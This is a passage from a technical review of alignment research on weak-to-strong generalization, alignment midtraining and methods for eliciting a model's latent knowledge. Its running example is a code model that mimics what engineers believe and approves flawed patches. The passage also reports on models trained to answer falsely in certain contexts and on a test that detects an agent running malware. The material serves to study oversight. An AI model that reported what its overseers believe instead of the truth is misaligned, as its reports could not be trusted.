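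Burns and colleagues also found that general-purpose regularizers did not help. They tried stronger penalties on large weights, randomly switching off parts of the network during training, and limiting how much training could change each layer, but did not tune these methods carefully. They note that their students were bad at copying the supervisor to begin with, and that regularizers might matter more for a student that copies easily.

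### Later studies that train on text before examples

By 2026, several groups were testing a broader version of the idea, called "alignment midtraining". Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. In alignment midtraining, the model learns to predict documents describing facts, rules or motives that its developers want to influence its later behavior. Developers usually write these documents with another AI model. Like generative fine-tuning, alignment midtraining uses ordinary text prediction, but its text is designed to favor a particular outcome, whereas Burns and colleagues used whatever conversations the task supplied.

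The effects sometimes last through later training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four versions of a model trained on different material about AI. All four then received the same further training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The versions trained on favorable accounts of AI remained better aligned than the baseline. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which trained a model on synthetic documents about compassion, suggests that material learned late may be more salient in memory. That would also favor doing generative fine-tuning just before training on the labels.

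Other results are less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* followed up on the first of these studies in March 2026. According to a later review of the field, it found that the effects tended to disappear when the model was later trained to reason, and that more realistic tests showed no clear improvement.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the problem of clean and flawed labels. It uses an invented world in which an AI dispatcher assigns trading voyages to ships' crews. The dispatcher can choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter that never mentions price. The charter rules out unqualified crews and ranks the rest by criteria such as how few voyages they have had that year.

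Baines and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers with one of two motives, following a charter or making a profit. After some ordinary assistant training, they trained the model on 8,192 example assignments in which both motives led to the same choice, then tested it on assignments where the motives conflicted. The model trained on documents about the charter followed it 90 percent of the time, and the model trained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time.

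This experiment is like the clean-label case, except that the model learns a motive instead of a reporter. The examples fitted both motives equally well, so which one the model learned depended on the earlier text. This is the best evidence that predicting text can act as the kind of prior ELK needs.

Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2 percent, with ones that contradicted the motive in the documents. One model's rate of following the charter fell from 90 to 13 percent, and the other's rate of choosing the cheapest crew fell from 92 to 46 percent. In the earlier example, 2 percent of patches also fool the engineers, so 20 of 1,000 labels are wrong in the same way.

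Training on more text did not protect the smaller models. The table shows how often versions of Gemma 3 12B followed the charter when it conflicted with price. The control models were trained on the same amount of unrelated text.

| Tokens of midtraining text | Charter text, no conflicting examples | Control, no conflicting examples | Charter text, 2 percent conflicting | Control, 2 percent conflicting |
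|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 18 percent | 21 percent | 7 percent | 9 percent |
| 5 million | 39 percent | 29 percent | 7 percent | 8 percent |
| 19 million | 49 percent | 18 percent | 9 percent | 6 percent |
| 50 million | 65 percent | 22 percent | 9 percent | 8 percent |

The charter text had a large effect that grew with the amount of text when there were no conflicting examples, but the effect almost vanished at every amount when there were. Under Bayes' rule, overcoming a stronger prior should take more contrary labels. Either 164 contrary labels were far more than enough even with 50 million tokens of charter text, or gradient descent gives the prior less weight than Bayes' rule would.

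The comparison with human supervisors is inexact. The conflicting examples all pointed to one simple rule, choosing the cheapest crew, which the control models already tended to follow. Engineers' misjudgments may be harder to summarize and so slower to learn. Baines and colleagues also ran most conditions only once, in an invented setting, and developers may have better ways to write the documents. Still, the result fits the concern that a prior that easily breaks ties may be far too weak to outweigh systematic errors.

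The kind of text also mattered. About half of the charter documents contained worked examples, in which a dispatcher applies the rules to particular crews. Charter-following in the 12-billion-parameter model rose from 22 to 65 percent with this usual mixture, but only to 37 percent when Baines and colleagues used general descriptions alone. For code review, this suggests that a model would learn more from examples of people judging particular patches than from general advice about safety. Unfortunately, comments on particular patches also contain the most information about what engineers believe.

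In another experiment, all the example assignments followed the charter but never required two of its seven clauses. This resembles having labels only for the cases people understand and relying on the text for the rest. The documents raised correct use of the two missing clauses from 19 to 53 percent in GLM-4.5-Air, and from 26 to 37 percent in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The text therefore helped only partly on cases without labels, even though it stated those clauses outright, and nobody could write such documents about flaws that no person understands.

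The effect of the charter documents also depended on the method of later training. In another Gemma model, they raised charter-following by 34 points when the model learned from example answers. The increase was only 8 points when the model learned by reinforcement, trying answers and receiving a reward for correct ones, although the reward never distinguished between the two motives.

Even where the documents stopped affecting choices, the models still remembered them. In ordinary conversation, the model that had seen conflicting examples described and endorsed the charter about as often as the one that had not. Models that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether these models had forgotten some of the rules or were ignoring them. Either way, a concept can be prominent enough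 to appear in a model's reasoning without determining its answer.

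## Experiments in which the supervisor is easy to imitate

Students in most weak-to-strong experiments have little basis for predicting a small model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues also ran several experiments in which they controlled how easily the student could imitate its supervisor.

### Agreement with the supervisor's errors

To see how much ordinary students copy their supervisors, they measured agreement, the share of test questions that the student and supervisor answer the same way. After plain training on weak labels, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the students must have copied some of its mistakes. For example, if a supervisor is right on 70 percent of questions and the student agrees with it on 80 percent, the student has repeated at least a third of the supervisor's errors.

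Reassuringly, larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones. This was unexpected because larger students have more capacity to fit the labels and were trained to do so. Agreement with the supervisor also fell as student size increased in chess and reward modeling, and Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama report the same trend. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when fine-tuned on limited data. Earlier work on distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs, also found that networks often fail to match their teachers even when they are large enough to do so.

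The language tasks had only two possible answers, so copying fewer of the supervisor's errors was the same as being more accurate on the questions it got wrong. Larger students may have copied fewer errors because they knew the tasks better, because they had no good model of the supervisor, or both. Only better knowledge of the task would be likely to help in the same way with human supervisors.

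The students could also learn their supervisor's errors if training continued. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before it had seen all the training data once. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy peaked gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end.

### The confidence loss

The formula for the confidence loss, which is meant to reduce this copying, is

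loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, weak label) + α × CE(student, student's own answer rounded to yes or no)

where CE, or cross-entropy, is the usual penalty for giving a target too little probability, and α is the weight on the student's own answer. The second term rewards the student for becoming more certain of that answer.

Over the first fifth of training, Burns and colleagues raised α from zero to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others. They also set the rounding cutoff so that half the answers in each batch became "yes". This cutoff works only if developers know roughly how often each answer is correct.

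The confidence loss reduced students' agreement with their supervisor mainly on questions where the supervisor was wrong. In a few of the most successful cases, students matched the correct answers more often than they matched their supervisor's. When students were much larger than their supervisors, using correct labels instead of weak ones to choose when to stop training added about 15 points of PGR with plain training, but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

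Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, offer a theoretical reason for the benefit. Their analysis suggests that a student trained with cross-entropy is more likely to outperform its supervisor if the student's predictions are more decisive. However, the confidence loss makes a student more decisive about the answers it already favors. If those are the answers the supervisor would give, both terms of the loss push the student toward imitation.

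### When the student can reproduce the supervisor exactly

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues built supervisors that the student could imitate exactly. They trained linear probes on a mid-sized model's activations on SciQ, a set of science questions. The supervisor was a probe that could use only the first k activations, while the student was a probe that could use all of them and could match the supervisor by giving the rest a weight of zero. Each supervisor learned from 10,000 correctly labeled examples and then labeled 13,000 more for the student.

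These students did little better than their supervisors and agreed with them much more often than the supervisors were right. Agreement still fell short of 100 percent, probably because the data were limited and training lightly penalized large weights.

Burns and colleagues then made labels of the same accuracy by flipping correct ones at random. Students trained on these were substantially more accurate than the labels. *SIMIT* (2026), a paper about models that train themselves on questions they have generated, gives the general principle that errors unrelated to the input leave the best solution unchanged even at substantial rates, while errors concentrated where the model already fails reinforce those failures.

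In a third version, Burns and colleagues used a probe on 300 activations as the supervisor and added varying amounts of random noise to its labels. The student was roughly as accurate as the probe had been before the noise. It removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as a human simulator would.

A student can therefore have a high PGR without correcting any of its supervisor's systematic errors. Suppose the probe is right 80 percent of the time, noise lowers the accuracy of its labels to 70 percent, and the student's ceiling is 90 percent. A student that reproduces the probe without the noise has a PGR of 50 percent. Likewise, a code model could outperform a team of engineers just by avoiding their careless mistakes, and still approve every faulty patch that all of them would judge correct.

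Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out the mathematics for students that fit a linear function to fixed features. They divide the supervisor's error into an inherited part, which the student's features can express, and a filtered part, which they can't. In terms of squared error,

supervisor's error = inherited part + filtered part

student's error = inherited part + A

where A is the error that would remain if the student trained on correct labels. The student does better than its supervisor only if the filtered part is larger than A. In the experiment with shared activations, the student's features could express everything the supervisor computed, which left almost nothing to filter. The formula also implies that giving a student more features has two effects. It can lower A, because the student can express more of the truth, but it can also increase the inherited part,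 because the student can express more of the supervisor's errors.

Li and Cai also prove that unlabeled data can't always reveal whether a student has improved on its supervisor. In one of their examples, two truths are compatible with the same inputs, supervisor and trained student. The student's squared error is higher than the supervisor's under one truth (4.25 versus 3.25) and lower under the other (8.25 versus 11.25). A sample of correct labels would show which case applies, but nobody has correct labels for patches that fool every engineer.

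### Different mistakes at the same error rate

Burns and colleagues next varied the kind of mistake in the labels for the language tasks while keeping the error rate equal to that of a real weak model. In each version, they started from correct labels and flipped a random selection, those for the longest questions, those for the shortest, those on which the ceiling model was least confident, or those on which it was most confidently correct. The students' results differed greatly across these five versions.

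With a real weak supervisor, students often improved for a while during training and then began to copy its errors. Students began copying much sooner when the errors fell on the longest questions, and often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random.

A student can learn errors based on length by learning the rule "give the opposite answer if the question is long", which doesn't require any concept of a supervisor. Human errors can also follow simple rules. If tired engineers approve every patch longer than 500 lines, for example, a model could learn to do the same without representing what engineers believe.

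Burns and colleagues tried to make a real supervisor harder to imitate by adding random noise to its labels. Students then imitated the original labels less closely, especially early in training. The noise hid the supervisor's systematic errors temporarily but did not remove them, and the students ended up no more accurate.

### Writing the weak label into the prompt

In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues ended every question with a short remark in which the writer called the proposed answer correct or incorrect, according to the weak label, and asked for the model's opinion. The student could match its training labels perfectly by copying one word.

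| Training of the student | Average PGR on the original tasks | Average PGR with the label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Weak labels only | about 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| Weak labels with the confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

Plain training lost its entire benefit. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but its average gain was too small to distinguish from zero. One likely reason is that α starts at zero. A student can probably learn to copy a word within a few batches, so its own answer already matches the supervisor's by the time that answer has much weight in the loss.

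The experiment kept the same tasks, weak labels and pretrained knowledge as before, and changed only whether the students could see the supervisor's answer. It is therefore strong evidence that easy access to a model of the supervisor can remove the benefit of weak-to-strong training. It also supports the concern about imitation saliency, that future models may find human labelers easy to imitate.

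However, a label in the prompt predicts the supervisor's answers much better than an internal concept of human belief would. It matches every answer, including random slips that no concept of the supervisor could predict, and the student only has to copy it. A code model would have to work out from the patch what an engineer would think, and would sometimes get it wrong. As the log-odds example showed, a less accurate simulator needs more labels to overcome the same prior. The prompt experiment is therefore closer to an upper limit on the damage from human supervision than to an estimate of it.

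None of these appendix experiments used generative fine-tuning, so they don't show whether making the task more salient beforehand would have protected the students. A more direct test would train two copies of a student on text from the task, with the supervisor's answers to other questions included in the text for only one copy. Both copies would then train on the same weak labels. If the copy trained on the supervisor's answers recovered less of the gap, that would suggest that text can make a supervisor easier to imitate.

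### Language models that share their supervisor's mistakes

Later studies measured systematic errors in more realistic settings. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of supervisors and students before weak-to-strong training. They tested 12 pairs of language models on 15 language tasks, with supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters and students of 7 to 9 billion. Their similarity measure corrects for the agreement expected from the two models' accuracy alone. They then trained the students with the confidence loss.

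Students gained less on tasks where their mistakes had been more like the supervisor's, with a correlation of −0.85. The correlation weakened to −0.35 after Goel and colleagues controlled for differences in accuracy between student and supervisor. They point out that a correlation can't establish that similarity caused the smaller gains.

On questions that the supervisor got wrong but a copy of the student trained on correct labels got right, the weak-to-strong students were right 71.9 percent of the time, so they avoided most of the errors they were able to avoid. On questions that the supervisor got right but that copy got wrong, they were right 42.2 percent of the time. Part of the gain therefore came from what the supervisor taught them, and a PGR calculation that treats the whole gain as elicited knowledge overstates the contribution of the student's prior.

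Sharing a supervisor's mistake is different from being able to predict it. A student that shares the mistake has no better answer to report, whereas a human simulator may know a better answer and still give the supervisor's. Goel and colleagues measured only shared mistakes. They also found, across 130 language models, that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when the models came from different developers. If developers use AI models instead of people to label data, the student might have made more of the supervisor's errors anyway.

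### Supervisors that rely on a misleading clue

A spurious correlation is a pattern that usually predicts the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with why it is right. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, most waterbirds appear in front of water, so a classifier can do well by using the background. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) tested weak-to-strong training on this and three similar image datasets. They drew supervisors and students from five pretrained vision models and trained only the final layer of each.

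They varied the share of images that break the pattern, such as waterbirds on land, in both the supervisor's training data and the student's. When the supervisor had learned from balanced data, students gained more if their own images were also balanced. When the supervisor had learned from the original skewed data, in which at most 5 percent of images broke the pattern, students did better than their supervisor if their own images were equally skewed, but their gain shrank as the share of such images in their data rose to 50 percent.

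This is surprising, since balanced data usually makes a classifier less dependent on the background. A likely explanation is that the supervisor makes most of its mistakes on the unusual images, so adding more of them gives the student more wrong labels to learn from. If this also holds for code, collecting more deceptive patches for the same engineers to label could make a code model worse.

Liu and colleagues propose retraining the student only on the examples it is most confident about, with a loss that penalizes confident disagreement with a label less. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. On Waterbirds, it raised accuracy on the hardest group of images by a relative 21 percent. With a skewed supervisor and balanced images, selecting examples mattered more than changing the loss. Accuracy on the hardest Waterbirds group fell by 8.6 points without the selection and by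 2.4 points with the ordinary loss.

The selection works partly by removing unusual images, many of which the supervisor had probably mislabeled. It would help with deceptive patches only if the student were less confident about them. A student with a good model of the engineers might be very confident that they would approve the patches, and the selection would then keep the wrong labels.

Systematic label errors can harm a student more or less than random ones, depending on the dataset. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026) compares students trained on labels from BiomedCLIP, a model for medical images, with students trained on labels that have the same number of random errors. The students trained on BiomedCLIP's labels had an AUC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) 0.08 to 0.20 lower on two datasets, but 0.027 to 0.044 higher on a set of chest X-rays. Unlike a random flip, a systematic error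 can carry some information, for instance if the labeler confuses two diseases that look alike. On images of skin lesions, adding correct labels shrank the disadvantage of BiomedCLIP's labels from about 0.19 with up to 100 correct labels to 0.075 with 1,000.

### Errors in labels for text

Named entity recognition, the task of finding and classifying names in text, provides some evidence on language models. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026), a smaller model learned the task from a large language model's labels. About 80 percent of the names the smaller model missed or only partly marked were in places where the large model had also made an error. For names it put in the wrong category, the figure was 55 percent. Some of this overlap may come from sentences that are hard for both models rather than from copying. The experiment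 also doesn't test a weak supervisor with a stronger student, because the labeler was the larger model.

Evidence on human errors is more limited. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark, NoiseBench, which compares simulated errors with real ones made by experts, crowd workers and automatic systems. The real errors were much harder for models to overcome, and methods designed for noisy labels fell short of what was possible. Experiments with random errors therefore probably make errors in human supervision look easier to correct than they are.

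Ordinary fine-tuning treats every annotator as equally reliable, so the model learns the errors of the less expert ones. To address this, *REALM* (2026) represents each annotator's expertise as the probability that their label is correct. For code review, this could help a model rely less on careless engineers. But the model can't use one number per engineer to identify a patch that fools even the best engineers.

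## Experiments in which another concept competes with the truth

Weak-to-strong training starts from a supervisor's labels. Other researchers have tried to find out what a model knows without labels, or with labels only for questions that are easy to check. Their methods depend almost entirely on what is salient in the model, so their results show which concept the methods find when another concept competes with the truth. These experiments come closest to testing the case in which human belief is as salient as the truth, though none uses generative fine-tuning.

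### Searching for truth without labels

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Collin Burns and others introduced in 2022, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. To apply it to code, a researcher would give the model the question "is this patch safe?" twice, followed once by "yes" and once by "no", and record the activations each time. Subtracting the average activation for each ending removes most of the difference that comes from the words "yes" and "no" themselves. A linear probe then turns each set of activations into a probability, and training adjusts the probe to minimize

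[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [min(p(yes), p(no))]²

summed over all the patches. The left-hand term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to one, and the right-hand term penalizes indecision. A probe that gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, while one that gives both 0.5 has a loss of 0.25.

This formula doesn't refer to truth, so a probe for whether an engineer would approve the patch could have exactly the same loss as a probe for truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that this is true of any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a patch has an even number of lines. Let h be 1 if the number of lines is even and 0 if it is odd, and take a probe with p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h. The two probabilities always add up to one and one of them is always zero, so the loss is zero, the lowest possible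 value.

They also prove that for any probe and any property, there is a second probe that tracks the property and has the same loss, under a slightly corrected version of that loss. The second probe replaces both of the first probe's probabilities with one minus their value wherever the first probe's answer differs from the property.

These theorems show only that such probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to express most of them, and training may never find them. The probe that training does find depends on the model, the prompt and the optimizer, so here too a prior determines the result.

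Farquhar and colleagues then tested which features the probes found in practice. They gave Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, a set of film reviews and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed" at random. Unsupervised probes did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. Many of the CCS probes instead perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

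In a more realistic version, the prompt included a character called Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and her opinion of the review, which was randomly set to positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but not the sentiment of the review. In a smaller model trained to follow instructions, the effect was equally clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times.

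In a third experiment, the model had to infer Alice's opinion from examples in the prompt. In these, Alice classified texts by topic correctly, except that she mislabeled those about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Farquhar and colleagues trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting weights. Almost half gave Alice's wrong answer for new texts about companies. Two simpler unsupervised methods and a probe trained on correct labels stayed accurate, so the truth was still readable from the activations.

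The probes may not have tracked Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that, in the film-review prompts, a probe could get the same results by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt.

They still expect the problem to affect better methods. Each person's beliefs are largely consistent with one another, so more consistency tests would not rule them out. They also doubt that researchers could list every truth-like concept in a model and pick out the right one, because a model of internet text may represent the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people.

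### Opinions, punctuation and politics as rivals

In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on more realistic data. They list human beliefs among the concepts that might compete with the truth, but none of their datasets is built around a misconception that most people share. The closest they come is one person's stated opinion.

Llama 3.1 8B was given two solutions to each of a set of grade-school math problems, one right and one wrong, and had to judge which was more correct. Canavan and colleagues gave one of the two solutions a distracting feature. They chose the solution at random, so the feature carried no information about which one was right. In one version, they wrote in the prompt that a professor had arrived at that solution's answer. In another, the solution had extra exclamation points, question marks and periods, and in a third it was in the past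 or future tense.

They also used two existing datasets in which every text has two labels. One consists of political claims from a fact-checking website, labeled for accuracy and for whether they lean left or right. The other consists of comments from a news site, labeled for qualities such as toxicity and sexual explicitness. For each dataset, the prompt specified which of the two labeled qualities the model should judge.

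Some of the methods used only prompts, and the simplest was to ask the question directly and compare the probabilities of "True" and "False". Bootstrapped few-shot prompting added examples labeled with the model's own earlier answers to the prompt, had the model label more examples, and repeated this several times. Other methods trained linear probes, including CCS and a method based on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the difference between the "yes" and "no" activations varies most. Another probe was trained on correct labels for an easy task, judging which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that it would also work on harder questions.

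| Data | Competing feature | Effect on the methods |
|---|---|---|
| Math solutions | A professor's answer | Most lost more than 10 points of accuracy |
| Math solutions | Extra punctuation | Most stayed within 5 points |
| Math solutions | Past or future tense | Most stayed within 2 points |
| Political claims, judged for accuracy | Political leaning | All but ensembles of PCA probes followed political leaning more closely than accuracy |
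| Online comments, judged for sexual explicitness | Toxicity | All but bootstrapped prompting matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better |

When the prompt was about political leaning instead, every method followed political leaning more closely than accuracy, as it should. The methods therefore tended to find the same feature regardless of the prompt.

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's answer did more harm than punctuation or tense because it was more salient. This is plausible, but they infer the salience only from the harm. Measuring a probe's accuracy for each feature before the test would have made the explanation easier to check.

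The professor is also an imperfect stand-in for the engineers who review code. The model can read the professor's opinion directly instead of inferring it, as with the weak labels that Burns and colleagues wrote into the prompt. And because the professor is right only half the time, a method that follows the professor gets a noticeably low score. A method that followed the engineers' opinion in the earlier example would score 98 percent, and nobody would notice a problem without correct labels for the patches that fool the engineers.

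### Combining probes and adding easy labels

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. One was ensembling, since even if the most salient feature is wrong, at least one of many probes may have picked out the right one. They combined the scores of 128 or 256 probes, using either random directions or the leading PCA directions. In one version, each new probe counted positively if it agreed with the ensemble on more than half the examples and negatively otherwise.

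The other remedy uses labels for easy questions to guide a search on hard ones. They trained a probe on a weighted sum of the CCS loss and its loss on the number comparisons. They also used the number comparisons to weight the probes in an ensemble, according to

weight ∝ e^((AUROC − 0.5) / 0.1)

where AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 therefore counts about 20 times as much as one with 0.6.

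Both remedies helped in some cases, but neither was reliable. Ensembles of PCA probes tracked the accuracy of the political claims rather than their politics, but still picked up the toxicity feature in the online comments. Rescaling the probes to give each equal influence worsened results on the math problems with a professor. A published method for reducing the effect of distracting features by grouping similar activations before normalizing them made no appreciable difference on those problems.

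Easy labels are also less useful for separating truth from human belief than from political leaning. A probe for political leaning doesn't help compare numbers, so it would get a low weight. A probe for what people believe would get about the same weight as a probe for truth, because people know which of two numbers is larger. Harder questions would not change this as long as people can answer them correctly.

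Two of their other tests bear on code review. One used sequences of ten computer commands from an AI system that was either doing only its assigned task or also downloading and running malware. When at least 99 percent of the training sequences were safe, as most real patches are, only the probe trained on number comparisons had an AUROC above 0.75. It reached 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but 0.67 with the 8B model. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the same work, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) add that performance was already low with equal numbers of safe and malicious sequences, which they attribute partly to salient features such as answer length.

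The other test mixed math solutions with political statements that have no objectively correct answer. A good method would be confident about the math and unsure about the politics. The unsupervised methods were often about as confident about both, and bootstrapped prompting, which was meant to find the truth, ended up marking all politically liberal answers as correct. This weakens the idea that one can recognize a model's own view by its definite answers to questions people can't settle, since the methods gave definite answers even when no answer was objectively correct.

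### Labels that predict one another

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) has done much better on standard tasks. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced it as a way to fine-tune a model on labels it generates itself. ICM looks for the set of labels with the highest

score = α × Σ log P(each label | all the other labels) − number of contradictions

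where α sets the balance between the two parts. The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the others, which suggests that they all reflect a single concept. The penalty for contradictions rules out trivial solutions, such as marking every answer correct.

The search usually begins with about eight randomly labeled examples. It then picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions this causes. It keeps the change if the score rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, though less often as the search goes on, which helps it recover from early mistakes. The search did only moderately worse when all the initial labels were wrong.

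| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking math solutions | 67.0 percent | 77.0 percent | 78.1 percent (correct labels) |
| Questions that attract misconceptions | 63.0 percent | 90.9 percent | 92.0 percent (correct labels) |
| Choosing the better chatbot reply | 53.0 percent | 68.0 percent | 65.5 percent (human labels) |
| Guessing which of two bloggers is male | Not tested | 79.7 percent | 80.5 percent (correct labels) |

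The result on misconceptions supports the optimistic view. Human belief could compete with the truth on these questions, yet ICM came within about a point of training on correct labels. However, people have already corrected these misconceptions in writing, so a model could do equally well by following expert opinion, as in the tests by Joshi and colleagues.

The blogger task goes further, because the five people Wen and colleagues recruited were right only about 60 percent of the time. ICM clearly did not settle on their judgments. But the text of a blog post depends on who wrote it, not on a stranger's guess about who wrote it. Representing the author's gender therefore helps a model predict ordinary text much more than representing a stranger's guess would. In this respect, blog posts are more like test logs than review comments.

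Wen and colleagues also built a task on which they expected ICM to fail. They generated pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and treated that poem as the better one. They told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than random guessing, because a method without labels can't find a concept that isn't salient for the task, and nothing about the model's idea of a good poem favors the sun.

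Human belief poses the opposite problem, because engineers' opinions of patches are also mutually predictable and free of obvious contradictions. Suppose the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the labels is 0.99 when they follow the engineers' opinions and 0.95 when they follow the truth. Over 1,000 patches, the log probabilities sum to about −10 and −51, so ICM would score the opinions higher. The truth would score higher only if the model could predict true labels from one another more confidently than it could predict the opinions from one another.

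Canavan and colleagues used bootstrapped prompting, not ICM, on their datasets. Earlier work had found that bootstrapped prompting gives similar accuracy with much less compute. The failures of bootstrapped prompting on political questions make it likely that ICM has similar weaknesses, though this is untested.

Wen and colleagues also used ICM at a larger scale, labeling 5,000 pairs of replies with a pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet. They trained a reward model on the labels, then used it to train an assistant. On average, the assistant scored as well as one whose reward model was trained on human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on math and coding. A stronger reward model used in commercial training scored both assistants, so the results don't show whether the assistant reports facts that people would miss.

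### Models that know the answer but give another

Unsupervised methods may miss a truth that other methods could still recover. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* by training models to give wrong answers in some contexts. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 kinds of question. The models learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule when "Bob" appeared. Under Bob's rule for addition, for example, a sum counts as correct only if its first digit is one too high.

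The probes were trained on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest. For Alice, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn either one, but for Bob the two differ. The best method, a classifier that used correct labels and pairs of opposite answers, reached an AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hardest questions. A probe trained on Bob's answers reached 0.53 and one trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts reached 0.87, so the method recovered about 75 percent of the gap between them. It recovered 89 percent when the test questions were no harder than the training questions.

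Probes on the middle layers usually kept tracking the truth when the name changed to Bob, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well as the best probe on the kind of questions it was trained on.

Unsupervised probes did better when they were trained on fewer examples. CCS recovered 54 percent of the gap when trained only on Alice's easy questions, but 15 percent when trained on all the questions, including Bob's. A PCA-based method fell from 54 to 36 percent. The main attraction of these methods is that they can use unlabeled data on hard questions, but here adding that data made them perform worse.

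The results show that a model can represent the truth in a readable form while giving false answers. But it is easier to keep a probe from learning Bob's rule than from learning what humans believe. Alice's labels contradict Bob's rule even on easy questions, so a probe that learned the rule would get some of those labels wrong. Engineers' opinions agree with every label the engineers get right, so a probe could fit those labels by learning the opinions instead of the truth. Fine-tuning the models on Alice's correct answers, including those to hard questions, may also have made the truth easier to find, and developers can't do this for questions whose answers nobody knows.

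### Where truth and belief sit in a model

A prior can separate truth from human belief only if the model represents them differently. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* tested whether models do this, using stories in which a character may miss an important event. In one, a barista fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. The barista either sees the swap or doesn't. Separate linear probes on Mistral-7B predicted what was really in the pitcher and what the barista believed was in it.

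Probes could read the true state from many of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between words, but could read the barista's belief from fewer. For the belief, probes on most heads did no better than chance, though some in the middle layers exceeded 80 percent accuracy.

The belief representation also affected the model's answers. Mistral-7B correctly answered 33 percent of questions about a character's false belief. Adding a direction for "true for the character, false in reality" to its activations raised this to 66 percent, though accuracy on true-belief questions fell from 95 to 85 percent.

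The truth may lose some of this advantage as models improve. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes evidence that belief representations become better and more reliable in larger models and after instruction tuning. But representations of other people's beliefs are still sensitive to irrelevant changes in the prompt, while those of the true state are fairly stable. An unstable belief concept would make a worse human simulator, so the direct translator keeps some advantage for now.

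The counterexample assumed that truth and belief are separate directions, but Steele, Wen and Han (2026) suggest a more complicated arrangement in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*. They gave models short texts, such as one in which Anna believes a cup is blue although it is red, and looked for small parts of the activations that they could copy from one text to another to change the model's answer.

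They found that models represent the color and the point of view in different places. A shared "slot" holds a color whether the question is about Anna's belief or the real cup. A part of the activations that controlled answers about belief had, on average, 87 to 95 percent as much control over answers about reality. Other components, which they call "routers", act at the end of the question and determine whose view of the cup the model reports. Copying a router from another text switched the model's answer between belief and reality every time, without carrying over that text's color. Belief and reality had distinct routers, and removing the belief router from OLMo-2-7B lowered correct answers about belief from 96 percent to zero.

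If a code model works in this way, extra text about patches could improve the information about each patch without affecting which view the model reports. Training on labels might then mostly select a router. Selecting the right one would be easier if the model already tended to report reality, and some evidence suggests it does. When asked for the cup's color with no mention of Anna or reality, the models gave the true color 75 to 100 percent of the time.

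This default may not extend to hidden flaws. Steele and colleagues stated both the belief and the truth in the text, so the models never had to work out a fact that people had missed. They also found that a linear probe perfectly distinguished belief from reality at the color words, even though the slot there did not control which view the model reported. A concept can thus be easy to read in one place while a different component determines the answer, which is a problem for using linear readability alone as a measure of salience.

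Role-play experiments point to a similar separation. Sturgeon and colleagues trained one probe to distinguish true statements from false ones. They trained another, using only false statements, to distinguish those a historical figure would have believed from those the figure would have rejected. The two probes' directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.003, which suggests that a simple probe could distinguish truth from a character's beliefs. But the second probe could not rely on truth to separate statements that were all false, so the design may account for some of the separation.

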